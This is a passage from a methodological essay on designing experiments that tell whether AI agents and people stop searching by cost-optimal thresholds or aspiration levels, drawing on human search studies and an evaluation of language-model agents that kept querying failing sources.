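So far, we have assumed that the searcher knows the distribution of option quality. If it has to learn the distribution while searching, poor draws can lower even an optimal threshold.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether all the suppliers on a long list come from a good pool, with values between 0 and 100, or a poor one, with values between 0 and 50. The agent knows this but doesn't see the result. A supplier worth more than 50 proves that the pool is good, and the agent's threshold is then 80. A value of 50 or less is twice as likely in the poor pool, so each one doubles the odds that the pool is poor.

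| Suppliers seen, all worth 50 or less | Chance that the pool is good | The agent should stop if its best supplier is worth at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | Should not stop |
| 2 | 20% | Should not stop |
| 3 | 11% | 48 |
| 4 | 6% | 41 |
| 5 | 3% | 38 |

Suppose the first four suppliers are worth 45, 20, 30 and 10. After the third, the agent should go on, because 45 is below 48. After the fourth, there is only a 3% chance that the next supplier will be worth more than 50, which would leave the agent 39 points better off on average. That chance adds about 1.1 points to the expected gain from continuing, and the chance of a supplier worth between 45 and 50 adds another 0.2. The total of about 1.3 is less than the fee of 2, so the agent should go back and take the supplier worth 45.

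In a log, this looks just like an adaptive aspiration level. The agent passed over a 45, drew some poor options, and then settled for the 45. *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026) shows, for a similar problem, that a searcher with free recall needs to know only its best value so far and its current beliefs. An adaptive aspiration level, by contrast, falls after poor draws whether or not they are informative.

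The experimenter can use this difference by tossing a new coin for each supplier. The first look then has the same odds as before, but a poor draw no longer changes the odds for the next one. The optimal threshold stays at 71.7 throughout, so a cost-optimal agent that sees 45, 20, 30 and 10 should keep searching. An adaptive agent should behave the same way in both versions. The experimenter should let the poor draws continue well past the fourth, because at that point an agent in the single-coin version loses only 0.6 points by taking one more look.

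In *Rational Choice Overload*, De Lara and Dean (2024) used almost this design with people. They gave 621 participants a default option worth 6 points and up to 20 hidden alternatives, which participants could uncover one at a time in a set order. In one group, all the alternatives on a list came from either a good or a bad distribution, with equal odds. In the other, they came from a single distribution that was the average of those two. In the instructions, the researchers explained this to both groups and told the second group that earlier values wouldn't help them predict later ones.

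In the first group, people were more likely to settle for the default when the early values suggested a bad list, even after controlling for how far down the first better option was. In the second group, the values people had seen predicted stopping less well. Both results support the idea that people learn about the list from the values they see. People also became more likely to stop the further they had searched, which De Lara and Dean attribute to fatigue, meaning each look takes more effort than the last. Fatigue is less of a concern for a language model with a constant fee, although a growing transcript could have a similar effect.

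Their theory also shows that when the searcher is learning, the optimal threshold may be higher if more options remain, because the searcher has more chances to use what it learns. An experimenter who uses list length as a test should therefore state the distribution.

Casner (2020), in *Learning while shopping*, also found that people's thresholds fell as they learned about the available offers, and suggested that learning may explain why people return to options they passed over. Many subjects began with a higher threshold than the theory recommends, apparently to get a sense of the market, and adjusted it later. An AI agent that doesn't know the pool might do the same, so turning down a good first supplier doesn't show that it has a high aspiration level.

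Learning can't fully explain why people return to earlier options. In the experiment by Düll and colleagues, at least 30% of people in every group went back to an earlier shop while other shops were still unvisited. This was about as common among people who knew the distribution as among those who didn't.

People can also learn about a pool over several searches. In *Learning in the Repeated Secretary Problem* (Goldstein, Suri and colleagues, 2017), people searched repeatedly for the highest value from a fixed distribution that they didn't know at first. After a small number of games, their estimated thresholds were close to optimal. An adaptive aspiration level could also move toward the optimum, so improvement with practice is weak evidence that people calculate their thresholds.

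### Telling searchers about the pool

If a searcher uses the distribution to set its threshold, telling it the distribution should change its behaviour, at least for the first few looks. Düll and colleagues tested this with prices between $3 and $6. Some people faced mostly high prices, some faced mostly low prices, and others faced prices that were all equally likely. Half of the groups saw a graph of the distribution, while the other half knew only that no price was above $6. The table shows the average number of shops people visited.

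| Prices | Platform | Saw the distribution | Didn't see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | Mechanical Turk | 10.49 | 12.49 |
| Mostly high | Mechanical Turk | 20.56 | 20.02 |
| Mostly low | Mechanical Turk | 13.78 | 13.70 |
| Mostly high | Prolific | 6.35 | 8.22 |
| Mostly low | Prolific | 2.97 | 6.55 |

On both platforms, people visited clearly more shops when most prices were high than when most were low. Seeing the price distribution made a significant difference only in the last row.

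This result doesn't show that people take the distribution into account, because a fixed standard predicts it too. Someone who will accept any price below $3.50 has to visit more shops when low prices are rare, with or without a graph of the distribution. A cost-optimal searcher would usually visit more shops in the high-price market too, so the number of looks is a poor measure here, as it was when the fee changed. Planted prices would have been more informative, because the researchers could have checked whether people accepted the same price more readily when they believed that most prices were high.

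The lack of an effect in the first four rows is some, but not strong, evidence against calculation. The number of visits varied so widely that the difference in the first row has a standard error of about two shops. People who didn't see the distribution may also have guessed it fairly well after a few visits. In the last row, those people didn't know that prices stopped at $3, so they may have kept hoping for something cheaper, while people who saw the graph knew that $3.20 was nearly as good as they could get. If so, at least some people used the information.

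### Shifting the pool for a language model

No published experiment appears to have changed the distribution of option quality for a language-model agent while keeping the search cost the same. In a related manipulation, *Calibrate-Then-Act* gave models the odds for each box, but each box held either a prize or nothing.

The nearest equivalent for other AI agents is *patch foraging*, in which an agent collects rewards from a patch that gradually runs out and must decide when to travel to a fresh one. *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022) explains that the optimal policy is to leave when the patch's reward rate falls below the average for the whole environment. An agent following this policy would leave a given patch sooner in a rich environment than in a poor one, whereas an agent with a fixed reward-rate threshold would leave at the same point in both.

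*World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports that agents that learn a model of their environment can come close to this policy, although they tend to stay in a patch too long. Such agents learn when to leave by training on the foraging task itself. A language model in the supplier task would instead have to work out a threshold from a description of a pool it may never have seen.

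*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* tested language models on sources that keep failing and others that recover after three failures. The models rarely used their own judgments of the results to decide when to stop. A model can therefore judge a source to be poor and keep querying it as before. If an agent's threshold doesn't move after an unannounced shift, the agent may still have detected the shift.

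A good experiment on language models would use values that a model can't infer from its training data. That data includes prices for laptops and hotel rooms, which may influence the model more than the range in the instructions. Even an abstract 0–100 scale is a problem, because 80 out of 100 resembles a good exam mark. The experimenter can invent a product and a unit, and change the starting point of the range in each run. If values lie between 1,340 and 1,440, a fee of 2 gives a reservation value of 1,420. The tool should report each value as a plain number, because sums like those in Caplin and colleagues' experiment would add work that the fee doesn't account for.

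The model has no existing standard for an unfamiliar range, so the experimenter has to let it form one. The agent could complete ten searches in the 1,340–1,440 pool, with its history still in the context, before every value rises by 50. The first supplier in the eleventh search is worth 1,435.

| | Shift announced | Shift not announced |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost-optimal agent** | Goes on, because its threshold is now 1,470 | Accepts at first, then adjusts as it learns |
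| **Agent that keeps a level of 1,420** | Accepts | Accepts |
| **Adaptive agent that has settled at 1,420** | Accepts at first, then raises its level after easy searches | Accepts at first, then raises its level after easy searches |

Only the cost-optimal agent should respond immediately to the announcement. The instructions in both conditions should state that the pool may change between searches and whether the agent will be notified. Otherwise, an agent that isn't notified of the shift has good reason to trust the old range.

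An agent that always wants the top fifth of the announced range would also respond immediately, so the experiment needs further runs with a range five times as wide and the fee still at 2. These runs can start with an empty context. If values lie between 1,340 and 1,840, the top fifth begins at 1,740 but the reservation value is about 1,795. An agent using the top-fifth rule would therefore accept a planted value of 1,770, while a cost-optimal agent would keep searching.

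The same setup can test whether the length of the list affects when the agent stops. The experimenter tells the agent that there are ten suppliers in some runs and forty in others. In every run, the first supplier is worth between 1,400 and 1,430. A cost-optimal agent with recall should start accepting at 1,420 whether the list is short or long. An agent that behaves like the students would accept lower values when the list is short.

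## Announcing a threshold, a rule or a budget

Besides changing the fee or the pool of suppliers, an experimenter can tell the agent something that doesn't affect its payoff, such as which scores count as good. A cost-optimal agent should ignore this, but an agent that stops at the first acceptable supplier needs a standard and may adopt this one. The wording matters because a slightly different announcement would make both agents stop at the same supplier.

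### Three ways to announce 70

In the base example, values lie between 0 and 100 and the fee is 2. Suppose the experimenter adds one of the following to the instructions:

- **A remark:** "A supplier worth 70 or more counts as good."
- **An instruction:** "Accept the first supplier worth 70 or more."
- **A new payoff:** the agent earns 70 points for any supplier worth 70 or more and nothing for any other, minus its fees.

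Only the remark can distinguish first-acceptable stopping from cost-optimal search. It changes neither the fee nor the pool of suppliers, so a cost-optimal agent keeps its old threshold. An agent that adopts 70 as its aspiration level stops at the first supplier worth at least 70, whatever the fee.

| Fee | Planted supplier | Cost-optimal agent | Agent that adopts 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | Goes on | Accepts |
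| 2 | 75 | Goes on | Accepts |
| 8 | 65 | Accepts | Goes on |

The last row is a useful check on whether the remark only makes the agent hastier. If it did, the agent would accept the 65, but the remark makes it search longer.

Both agents may simply obey the instruction, so the result measures obedience. Even a cost-optimal agent loses only 1.7 points on average, at a fee of 2, by stopping at 70 as instructed instead of at 80.

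With the new payoff, stopping at 70 is optimal. An agent that holds a supplier worth 70 gains nothing from another look. An agent that holds only worse suppliers has a 30% chance of earning 70 points from the next one, an average gain of 21 points, so it should keep searching at any fee below 21. Many real requests probably have this form, as when a traveller needs a hotel room under an expense limit and doesn't benefit from a cheaper one.

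The payoff below 70 also matters. If the agent earns a supplier's full value up to 70 and nothing extra above that, the optimal threshold is 68.4 at a fee of 0.5, 63.9 at a fee of 2 and 50 at a fee of 8, so changing the fee would still separate the two rules.

If calling a certain score good doesn't move an agent's threshold, that is weak evidence of cost-optimal search, because an agent that already has an aspiration level of 80 may ignore the remark too. The test therefore works best in an invented unit, for which the agent is unlikely to have an aspiration level already. The experimenter can also call 70 good in half of the runs and 90 good in the other half. An agent that adopts whatever number it hears will move its threshold by the full 20 points. If the threshold moves by only 5 points, the agent may be weighing the cost of a look while being partly influenced by the announced number.

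### When the agent reads the remark as an order or a hint

A language model may take "70 counts as good" as a polite request to stop at 70. To check, the experimenter can add a disclaimer in some runs: "This is not a target. You may accept any supplier or keep looking, and only your score matters." If the agent accepts a planted supplier rated 75 after the remark alone but not when the disclaimer follows, it probably took the remark as a request.

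The agent may also infer from the remark that few suppliers score far above 70, in which case stopping at 70 could be optimal. At a fee of 2, for example, 70 is the reservation value if supplier values run from 0 to about 89. The experimenter should repeat the true range after the remark and, in a separate copy of the conversation, ask the agent for the chance that the next supplier is worth more than 90, which is 10%.

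Finally, the number itself may influence the agent, regardless of what the sentence around it means. Experimenters can control for this by mentioning 70 in an irrelevant sentence, such as "This is list number 70."

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The remark lowers the threshold, but not with the disclaimer | The agent took the remark as an instruction |
| The remark lowers the threshold, and the agent gives a chance well below 10% | The agent took the remark as information about the pool |
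| The list number lowers the threshold just as much | The number influenced the agent |
| The remark lowers the threshold despite the disclaimer, the agent answers 10%, and the list number has no effect | The agent adopted 70 as its aspiration level |

### Asking searchers to state a threshold first

The searcher can instead announce a threshold to the experimenter. In *Direct Tests of the Reservation Wage Property*, Cox and Oaxaca (1992) had 30 students play a job-search game. Each search lasted up to 20 periods, and offers were equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. In the first half of the experiment, students saw each offer and then decided whether to stop. In the second half, they had to write down the lowest offer they would accept before seeing each offer. The search ended if the offer was at least this number and continued if it wasn't.

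Students had a reason to state the number carefully because it was binding. Cox and Oaxaca contrast this with a 1976 survey that asked unemployed Americans for the lowest wage they would accept. Those workers could ignore their answers when a real offer came.

Cox and Oaxaca compared the optimal rule for someone who cares only about the average payoff with a naive rule. The naive rule, which is almost a fixed aspiration level, requires an offer of at least 6, just above the average, until the last period, and then accepts anything. Stopping times did not distinguish the two rules, since the optimal rule fit 359 of 480 searches and the naive rule fit 362. The stated thresholds were much more informative, and the researchers used them to reject both rules in every version of the game.

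The students' thresholds were consistent with a model that allows for risk aversion, at least in periods when two or more people were still searching. But this test was easier to pass, because the model only requires that average thresholds be no higher than those of someone who doesn't mind risk. Students with a low fixed standard would also have passed, unless their searches lasted into the final few periods. The experiment therefore rules out a fixed standard of 6 as a description of the group, but not every fixed standard.

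Stating a threshold may also change how people search. Cox and Oaxaca found this effect in the first two versions of the game but not in later ones. Everyone had already played the ordinary game, so practice may have affected the comparison.

Kittaka, Mikami and Shimada (2021), in *Behavioral Changes in Different Designs of Search Experiments*, compared three search procedures more systematically. They had 103 Osaka University students complete 20 rounds of each procedure, with the procedures in random order. Values ran from 1 to 20, low values were more common, and each look cost 1. Students could keep the best value they had found in a round.

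| Procedure | Average looks | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| State a threshold before each offer | 3.10 | 8.30 |
| See each offer, then continue or stop | 3.13 | 8.44 |
| Choose which of 16 face-down cards to turn over | 3.38 | 8.41 |
| Optimal search, ignoring risk | 4.54 | 9.03 |

Theory predicts the same number of looks in all three procedures. Students looked significantly more often when they could choose the cards themselves, but stating a threshold made no significant difference compared with responding to each offer. Students who avoided risk in a separate task stopped sooner when they had to state a threshold, but not in the other two procedures.

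Students often changed their stated threshold during a search. They stated more than one threshold in 1,408 rounds. The last was the same as the first in 46% of these rounds, lower in 42% and higher in 12%. A falling threshold could reflect an adaptive aspiration level, but the procedure gave students another reason to lower it. A student who wanted to go back to an earlier offer had to pay for one more look and state a threshold low enough to end the search. When students began by asking for 20, the highest possible value, their last threshold averaged 3.6. An experiment on AI agents should avoid this problem by letting the agent accept an earlier supplier without another look.

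Hey, Permana and Rochanahastin (2017), in *When and how to satisfice*, studied whether people would choose to set an aspiration level at all. They gave 48 people 100 problems each. Every problem had five hidden payoffs between 1 and 100, but people didn't know how many there were or how likely each value was. They had three choices:

- take the lowest payoff for free,
- pay a larger fee to receive the highest payoff, or
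- pay a smaller fee to name an aspiration level and learn whether any payoff reached it.

People could name several levels in turn, paying a small fee each time. They then received the lowest payoff that met the highest level known to be achievable. In one example, the payoffs are 55, 18, 75, 19 and 9, the smaller fee is 1 and the larger is 10. Taking the free payoff earns 9, and paying the larger fee for the highest payoff earns 65. Someone who asks about 40 and then 70 pays the smaller fee twice, learns that both levels are achievable, and earns 73.

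Hey and colleagues tested a theory by the economist Charles Manski, in which people try to limit their largest possible regret. The theory specifies when to set an aspiration level, and each level should be halfway between the lowest and highest values still possible. People's choices among the three options matched the theory in only 56% of problems. They took the free payoff half the time, but under the theory they should have taken it in 17.5% of problems. The levels they named were closer to the prediction, rising almost point for point with the halfway value but about 7 points higher.

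Manski's aspiration level comes from a calculation using the range, so this doesn't show whether people have fixed standards. It does suggest that an AI agent asked for a threshold might take a shortcut and name a number near the middle of the range. In the supplier task, the middle is 50, which is also the reservation value at a fee of 12.5, so the experimenter should avoid that fee.

Before each look, the tool could require an AI agent to state the minimum value it would accept, then end the search when a supplier reaches it. Each run then gives a threshold instead of a single acceptance or refusal, so comparing thresholds at fees of 0.5, 2 and 8 takes far fewer runs. Because asking for a minimum may itself prompt the agent to calculate one, the experimenter should also plant suppliers in runs that don't ask. If an agent states a threshold of 80 but accepts a planted supplier worth 72 in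 those runs, its stated threshold predicts its usual behaviour poorly.

### Agents that don't act on their own judgments

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* found a gap of this kind in AI agents, though it studied when agents give up on a source of information rather than when they accept an option. The agents used tools that searched ten paragraphs to answer questions that each required two facts. They could take up to eight actions per question, including submitting the answer.

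The researchers made the source fail by replacing its results with paragraphs from unrelated questions. There were six versions: the source worked throughout, failed throughout, failed from the third result onwards, or recovered after one, two or three failures. An agent would miss evidence if it immediately gave up on a source that later recovered, and would waste all its actions if it kept trying one that never recovered.

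After each result, the researchers asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether the result had been useful. Every model whose judgments they recorded judged a failing source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. The next table covers questions on which the source kept failing and a model judged five results in a row useless.

| Agent | Questions | Share on which the unaided agent went on to answer |
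|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 282 | Under 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 292 | Under 1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 284 | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 284 | Under 1% |
| Search-R1 | 165 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65 | At most 55% |

The two Claude models' judgments come from separate runs on the same questions. Search-R1, a small model trained to use a search tool, also labeled 89% of real results useless, so its judgments carry little information.

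Most of the agents kept searching until they ran out of actions, even though they could sometimes have answered from memory. When the researchers made Claude Haiku 4.5 answer after five useless results, it was right on 114 of the 284 questions. The three smallest general models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, succeeded 15% to 17% of the time when they answered at that point and at most 7% of the time when they continued.

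The agents' beliefs about their chances don't explain this well. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where answering was the better choice by its own estimates. The basic instructions may be a better explanation, because they didn't mention the limit of eight actions or say that an unanswered question counted as wrong. The researchers therefore tested the agents with fuller instructions.

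### Comparing histories of equal length

An agent that answers more often after four or five failures than after one or two may be stopping because of the time rather than the evidence. Failures accumulate as time passes, so even an agent that always answers at its sixth action would show this difference. In a simulation, such an agent showed a difference of 50 percentage points.

The researchers instead compared histories with the same number of results. For example, after five results an agent might have judged them in one of these ways:

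| History | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All useless | Useless | Useless | Useless | Useless | Useless |
| One useful | Useless | Useful | Useless | Useless | Useless |

An agent that stops after enough useless results in a row should answer more often in the first history. An agent that decides by elapsed time should answer equally often in both. An agent that answers more often in the second may be relying on the useful result. The researchers made this comparison after three, four, five and six results. They excluded the final action because every agent has to answer then or not at all.

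The researchers tested several additions to the instructions. One told the agents that they could answer from memory, and another told them to answer after five useless results in a row. The budget condition gave them permission to answer from memory, a limit of eight actions and a counter of the actions remaining. The price condition included all the budget information and also told the agents that each search lost them 0.05 points, while a correct answer earned 1 point. In another condition, the agents saw a running count of the results they had judged useless. Finally, the software enforced the rule by allowing only an answer after the agents had judged five results useless.

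The table gives the percentage-point difference in answering rates between the two kinds of history. A positive number means the agent answered more often when every result had been useless.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | −11 | −2 | −6 | −7 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −16 | −19 | −32 | +1 |
| Budget stated | −18 | −10 | −20 | 0 |
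| Rule stated | −31 | +9 | −18 | +8 |
| Budget and price stated | −18 | −17 | −19 | +9 |
| Running count shown | −24 | −14 | −15 | Not tested |
| Rule enforced by software | +33 | +37 | +33 | +33 |
| Budget stated and rule enforced | +21 | +27 | +20 | +19 |

Positive numbers are expected in the last two rows because the software made the agents stop. They mainly show how large the difference would be if an agent followed the rule. By this standard, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed the stated rule only partly, while Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B often answered early regardless of what they had judged. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a small model will obey the instruction to stop at 70.

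Allowing Qwen3-8B to answer from memory made it stop sooner, but often too soon. When the source would have recovered after three failures, the model answered before seeing a real result on 55% of questions. Turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode had a similar effect. When the source kept failing, the model answered 97% of questions, up from 11%, but it also answered too early on many questions where the source would have recovered.

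Claude Haiku 4.5 responded strongly to the budget and price. It answered 98.5% of questions on a failing source, and its overall success rate rose from 52% to 66%. But the difference between histories of equal length was only about 1 point, which is consistent with the evidence having no effect. The researchers didn't test the budget alone on this model, so the price may not have caused the change. They had also fixed some formatting problems since the earlier runs, which probably explains a little of the improvement.

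Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that, without added instructions, based its decision to stop partly on the evidence. It answered 12 points more often when the source failed from the start than when it failed only from the third result onward. The researchers tested it on only 100 questions and in two conditions, so its response to a stated rule, budget or price is unknown. Most of the study's evidence comes from small models, and more capable ones may behave more like Claude Sonnet 5.

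The general pattern held on 300 new questions and in a fact-checking task. It also held when the failed results were on topic and therefore harder to dismiss, although agents then answered somewhat more often after five useless judgments. But to give up on a broken source, an agent has to notice that evidence is accumulating. In the supplier task with a known distribution, a run of poor suppliers shouldn't change a cost-optimal agent's threshold. An agent could therefore do badly with a broken source and still weigh costs correctly in the supplier task.

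### Doubling the budget

Stating the budget made the three smallest general models answer far more questions, but on a failing source, between 51% and 79% of their answers came on the eighth and last action. This late answering was not visible in their scores. Across the six versions, Qwen3-8B answered 46.4% of questions correctly with the budget stated and 47.4% with the rule enforced, although it stopped for different reasons in each case.

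The researchers then doubled the limit to 16 actions. The next table shows the results for the source that kept failing when the instructions stated the budget.

| Model | Median answering action, limit of 8 | Limit of 16 | Tool calls, limit of 8 | Limit of 16 | Correct, limit of 8 | Limit of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 16 | 6.8 | 13.4 | 9% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 16 | 7.0 | 14.4 | 6% | 5% |
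| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 16 | 5.8 | 12.0 | 20% | 18% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 | 7 | 4.6 | 6.7 | 33% | 35% |

The first three models kept searching until the deadline, and the extra searches brought no benefit. With the rule enforced, each model's median answering action was the same at both limits.

Doubling the budget isn't enough to show why an agent stops. When the budget was doubled, Qwen3-32B's typical stopping point moved by only one action, so it wasn't waiting for the deadline. But with the budget stated, it answered equally often after searches of the same length, whether or not an earlier result had been useful. It seems to have stopped mainly based on how long it had been searching.

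### Ruling out clocks and deadlines in the supplier task

An experimenter can use both methods in the supplier task. The agent sees four poor suppliers, worth 40, 30, 55 and 20, and then a fifth worth either 85 or 60. By then it has made the same number of calls and paid the same fees in every run, so a difference in behavior between the 85 runs and the 60 runs can't come from a clock or a spending limit. The agent is limited to ten calls in some runs and twenty in others.

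| Rule | 85, limit of 10 | 60, limit of 10 | 85, limit of 20 | 60, limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 80, calculated or fixed | Accepts | Goes on | Accepts | Goes on |
| Stops after five looks | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Stops halfway to the limit | Accepts | Accepts | Goes on | Goes on |
| Stops on the last call | Goes on | Goes on | Goes on | Goes on |

An agent that keeps searching in all four conditions may be waiting for its last call, or it may have a threshold above 85. The experimenter can tell which by planting a 97 at the seventh position, well before either limit. The agent should accept it if it has a high threshold, but not if it is waiting for its last call.

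People seem less likely to stop after a fixed time, since a time limit poorly described how students searched through sums of money. The results above make it essential to check for this kind of stopping in AI agents before interpreting any change in the number of looks.

The agent must have recall in these runs, because without it a cost-optimal agent would also have good reason to respond to the limit.

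## Combining the manipulations and reading the result

No single manipulation separates all the rules. For example, changing the fee separates cost-optimal search from a fixed standard, but it can't separate a fixed standard from an adaptive one, because both ignore the fee. An experimenter therefore has to combine several manipulations. The experimenter also has to allow for noise in the agent's choices.

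### The predictions side by side

The next table assumes that the agent knows the range of values, has recall unless the column specifies no recall, and starts each run with an empty context. An agent that stops at the deadline uses all its calls and then takes the best supplier it has found.

| Rule | Moving a 95 later in the list | Forbidding recall on a short list | Raising the fee | Adding 50 to every value | Remarking that 70 is good |
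|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed aspiration | Chosen less often | Same threshold | Same threshold | Same threshold | Threshold may move to 70 |
| Adaptive aspiration | Chosen less often | Threshold falls after each miss, with or without recall | Same threshold | Same threshold at the first supplier | Starting level may move to 70 |
| Cost-optimal search | Chosen less often, unless looks are free | Threshold falls as the list runs out, but only without recall | Threshold falls | Threshold rises by 50 | Same threshold |
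| Fixed sample | Chosen equally often within the sample, never after it | Same number of looks, but takes the last supplier | Same number of looks, or a smaller planned sample | Same number of looks | Same number of looks |
| Full comparison | Chosen equally often everywhere | Has to take the last supplier | Looks at everything | Looks at everything | Looks at everything |
| Deadline | Chosen equally often up to the deadline, never after it | Has to take the last supplier it reaches | Same number of looks | Same number of looks | Same number of looks |

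Each manipulation on its own leaves some rules confounded:

| Manipulation used alone | Two rules it can't separate | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Order, with a fee for each look | Fixed aspiration and cost-optimal search | Raise the fee or shift the range |
| Recall, on a list of five | Fixed sample of five and full comparison | Put a 95 sixth on a longer list |
| Fee | Fixed and adaptive aspiration | Plant an 85 first in some runs and after several poor suppliers in others |
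| Fee | Full comparison and deadline | Change the limit on calls |
| Range of values | Cost-optimal search and a relative standard, such as the top fifth of the range | Raise the fee |
| Remark that 70 is good | Cost-optimal search and a fixed aspiration that ignores the remark | Raise the fee |

The core experiment can cross two fees, 2 and 8, with two ranges, 0–100 and 50–150. A cost-optimal agent's threshold should be 80 at the low fee and 60 at the high fee on the lower range, and 130 and 110 on the upper range. An agent with an aspiration level of 80 uses that threshold in all four conditions. An agent that accepts only the top fifth of the range uses 80 on the lower range and 130 on the upper one, whatever the fee. Further runs that vary the call limit and the position of the planted option can then check for deadlines and adaptive standards.

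### Could a hidden cost explain the threshold?

Suppose an agent stops at 60 when the fee is 2. Its implied cost is 8, so the agent could still be cost-optimal if each call had a hidden cost of 6 on top of the fee. More runs in the same setting cannot rule this out.

Changing the setting can, provided the hidden cost stays at 6. If the fee rises to 8, the total cost becomes 14 and the threshold should fall to

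100 − √(200 × 14) ≈ 47

The next table gives the predictions for this change and two others. It also covers a relative standard and a strong dislike of risk, which could also explain a threshold of 60.

| Condition | Fixed aspiration of 60 | Hidden cost of 6 | Top 40% of the range | Strong dislike of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee 2, range 0–100 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Fee 8, range 0–100 | 60 | 47 | 60 | 13 |
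| Fee 2, range 50–150 | 60 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Fee 2, range 25–75 | 60 | 47 | 55 | 53 |

The upper range gives the clearest evidence against a fixed standard, because the other explanations all predict a threshold 50 points higher. Changing the fee then distinguishes between those explanations. Lowering the fee would be much less useful than raising it, because at a fee of 0.5 the agent with the hidden cost would still have a total cost of 6.5 points per look, and its threshold would rise only to about 64.

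If the agent stops at 60 in every condition, the cost-optimal account can explain this only if the hidden cost changes between conditions. It would have to be 6 points in the original setting, zero when the fee is 8, 38.5 points on the upper range and 0.25 points on the narrow one. It is hard to see why the hidden cost of the same tool call should rise from 6 to 38.5 points because every supplier scores 50 points higher.

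A mathematical result supports using several settings. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2020) considers an observer who doesn't know a person's costs but watches them decide when to stop in several environments. The behaviour is consistent with optimal stopping if some set of costs makes each strategy at least as good, in its own environment, as the strategies used in the others. With only one environment, there are no other strategies to compare, so any behaviour is consistent. Adding environments narrows the range of costs that could explain the behaviour, although the method still yields a set of possible costs rather than a single figure.

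An agent with the same threshold everywhere would also pass this comparison, because the strategies being compared would be identical and none could do worse than another. The supplier task allows a stricter test because the experimenter sets the fees and the ranges, and can therefore calculate how far the threshold should move.

### What the hidden-cost test assumes

The main assumption is that the hidden cost is the same for every look and in every condition. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy make a similar assumption when they hold the cost of each observation fixed across environments. The assumption can fail if changing a plan is costly, as in *Sequential Search with Planning*. For an agent that has planned five calls, the sixth might then cost more than the fifth. To limit this problem, the experimenter can keep the list the same length and plant the option at the same position in every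 condition.

Measuring the hidden cost separately would also help. Before the search begins, the experimenter can offer the agent 3 points to make one extra call that reveals nothing. An agent that treats each call as a loss of 6 points should refuse, while one with no hidden cost should accept. If an agent readily accepts such offers, a hidden cost of 6 points is a poor explanation for its stopping early.

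The test also assumes that the agent cares only about its average score. Schunk and Winter (2005), in *The Relationship Between Risk Attitudes and Heuristics in Search Tasks*, point out that an unusual threshold may be optimal given the searcher's attitude to risk. In their experiment, 68 students at the University of Mannheim searched for a low price on an item worth €500 to them. Prices averaged €500, with a standard deviation of about €10, and each look cost €1. The optimal rule for someone who doesn't mind risk is to accept €490 or less.

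Of the 64 students in the analysis, 55% accepted higher prices than this and 42% held out for lower ones. Attitudes to risk could justify both, because a risk-averse student should accept higher prices and a risk-seeking student should hold out for lower ones. Schunk and Winter tested this by also giving the students 64 choices between lotteries. The rank correlation between risk aversion and the highest price a student would accept was −0.07, which was not significant. Students who were more sensitive to losses than to gains tended to stop sooner, with a correlation of 0.28. The lotteries involved much larger sums than the search task, so the researchers had to assume that the students would rank in the same order of risk aversion at both scales.

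The same kind of check works for an AI agent. The last column of the table above assumes an exponential utility function, the form Schunk and Winter used, with enough risk aversion to produce a threshold of 60 at a fee of 2. An agent with those preferences would rather have 4 points for certain than a 50% chance of 100. If the agent turns down the 4 points, that amount of risk aversion can't explain its threshold.

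### Why scores discriminate poorly

Comparing the agent's average score with the best possible one would be simpler but less informative, because a wrong threshold lowers the score only slightly. In the base example, with a fee of 2, thresholds of 70 and 60 earn 78.3 and 75 points, against 80 for the optimal threshold, because lower total fees make up for much of the loss in quality.

Individual scores also vary by much more than these differences, with a standard deviation of 10 to 12 points. An experimenter would need about 620 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of telling a threshold of 80 from one of 70 by score, at the 5% significance level. Schunk and Winter give the same warning about people. Searchers in earlier experiments earned nearly as much as they would have with the optimal rule, but this may only mean that departing from the rule reduced their earnings only slightly.

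### Measuring a threshold with planted options

Planted options are more efficient because they show the agent a value on which the rules disagree. The experimenter has to allow for noise, since a language model may accept a supplier in one run and turn down the same supplier in the next. A standard way to describe this is the *probit model*, which treats the threshold as if it wobbled from one decision to the next. If the threshold is T on average and the wobble has a standard deviation of σ, the agent accepts a supplier worth v with probability

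Φ((v − T)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ is 0.5 when the supplier is exactly at the threshold and approaches 1 as the supplier's value rises.

Suppose σ is 10 and the planted supplier is worth 70. The cost-optimal threshold is 80 at a fee of 2 and 60 at a fee of 8. An agent accepts the planted supplier with probability 0.16 at the first threshold and 0.84 at the second, so about ten runs at each fee would give an 80% chance of detecting the shift.

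Small shifts take far more runs to detect. A rise in the acceptance rate from 45% to 55%, for example, takes about 390 runs in each condition. With the same noise, that rise corresponds to a threshold only 2.5 points lower, roughly the drop a cost-optimal agent would show if the fee rose from 2 to 2.5. Changing the fee by more greatly reduces the number of runs needed.

Caplin and colleagues used a probit model to estimate the thresholds of students who searched through written sums. They note that the noise could arise because a student had only a rough idea of the threshold or misjudged the value of an option. They also considered a model in which people make random mistakes at a constant rate, but rejected it as implausible because small errors should be more common than large ones. A language model, however, might occasionally call the wrong tool, whatever the supplier is worth. The experimenter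 can estimate how often this happens by including a few suppliers worth 5, which almost any rule would reject, or 99, which almost any rule would accept.

A single planted value can't distinguish a lower threshold from noisier decisions. The next table adds a second planted value.

| Agent | Accepts a 70 | Accepts a 90 |
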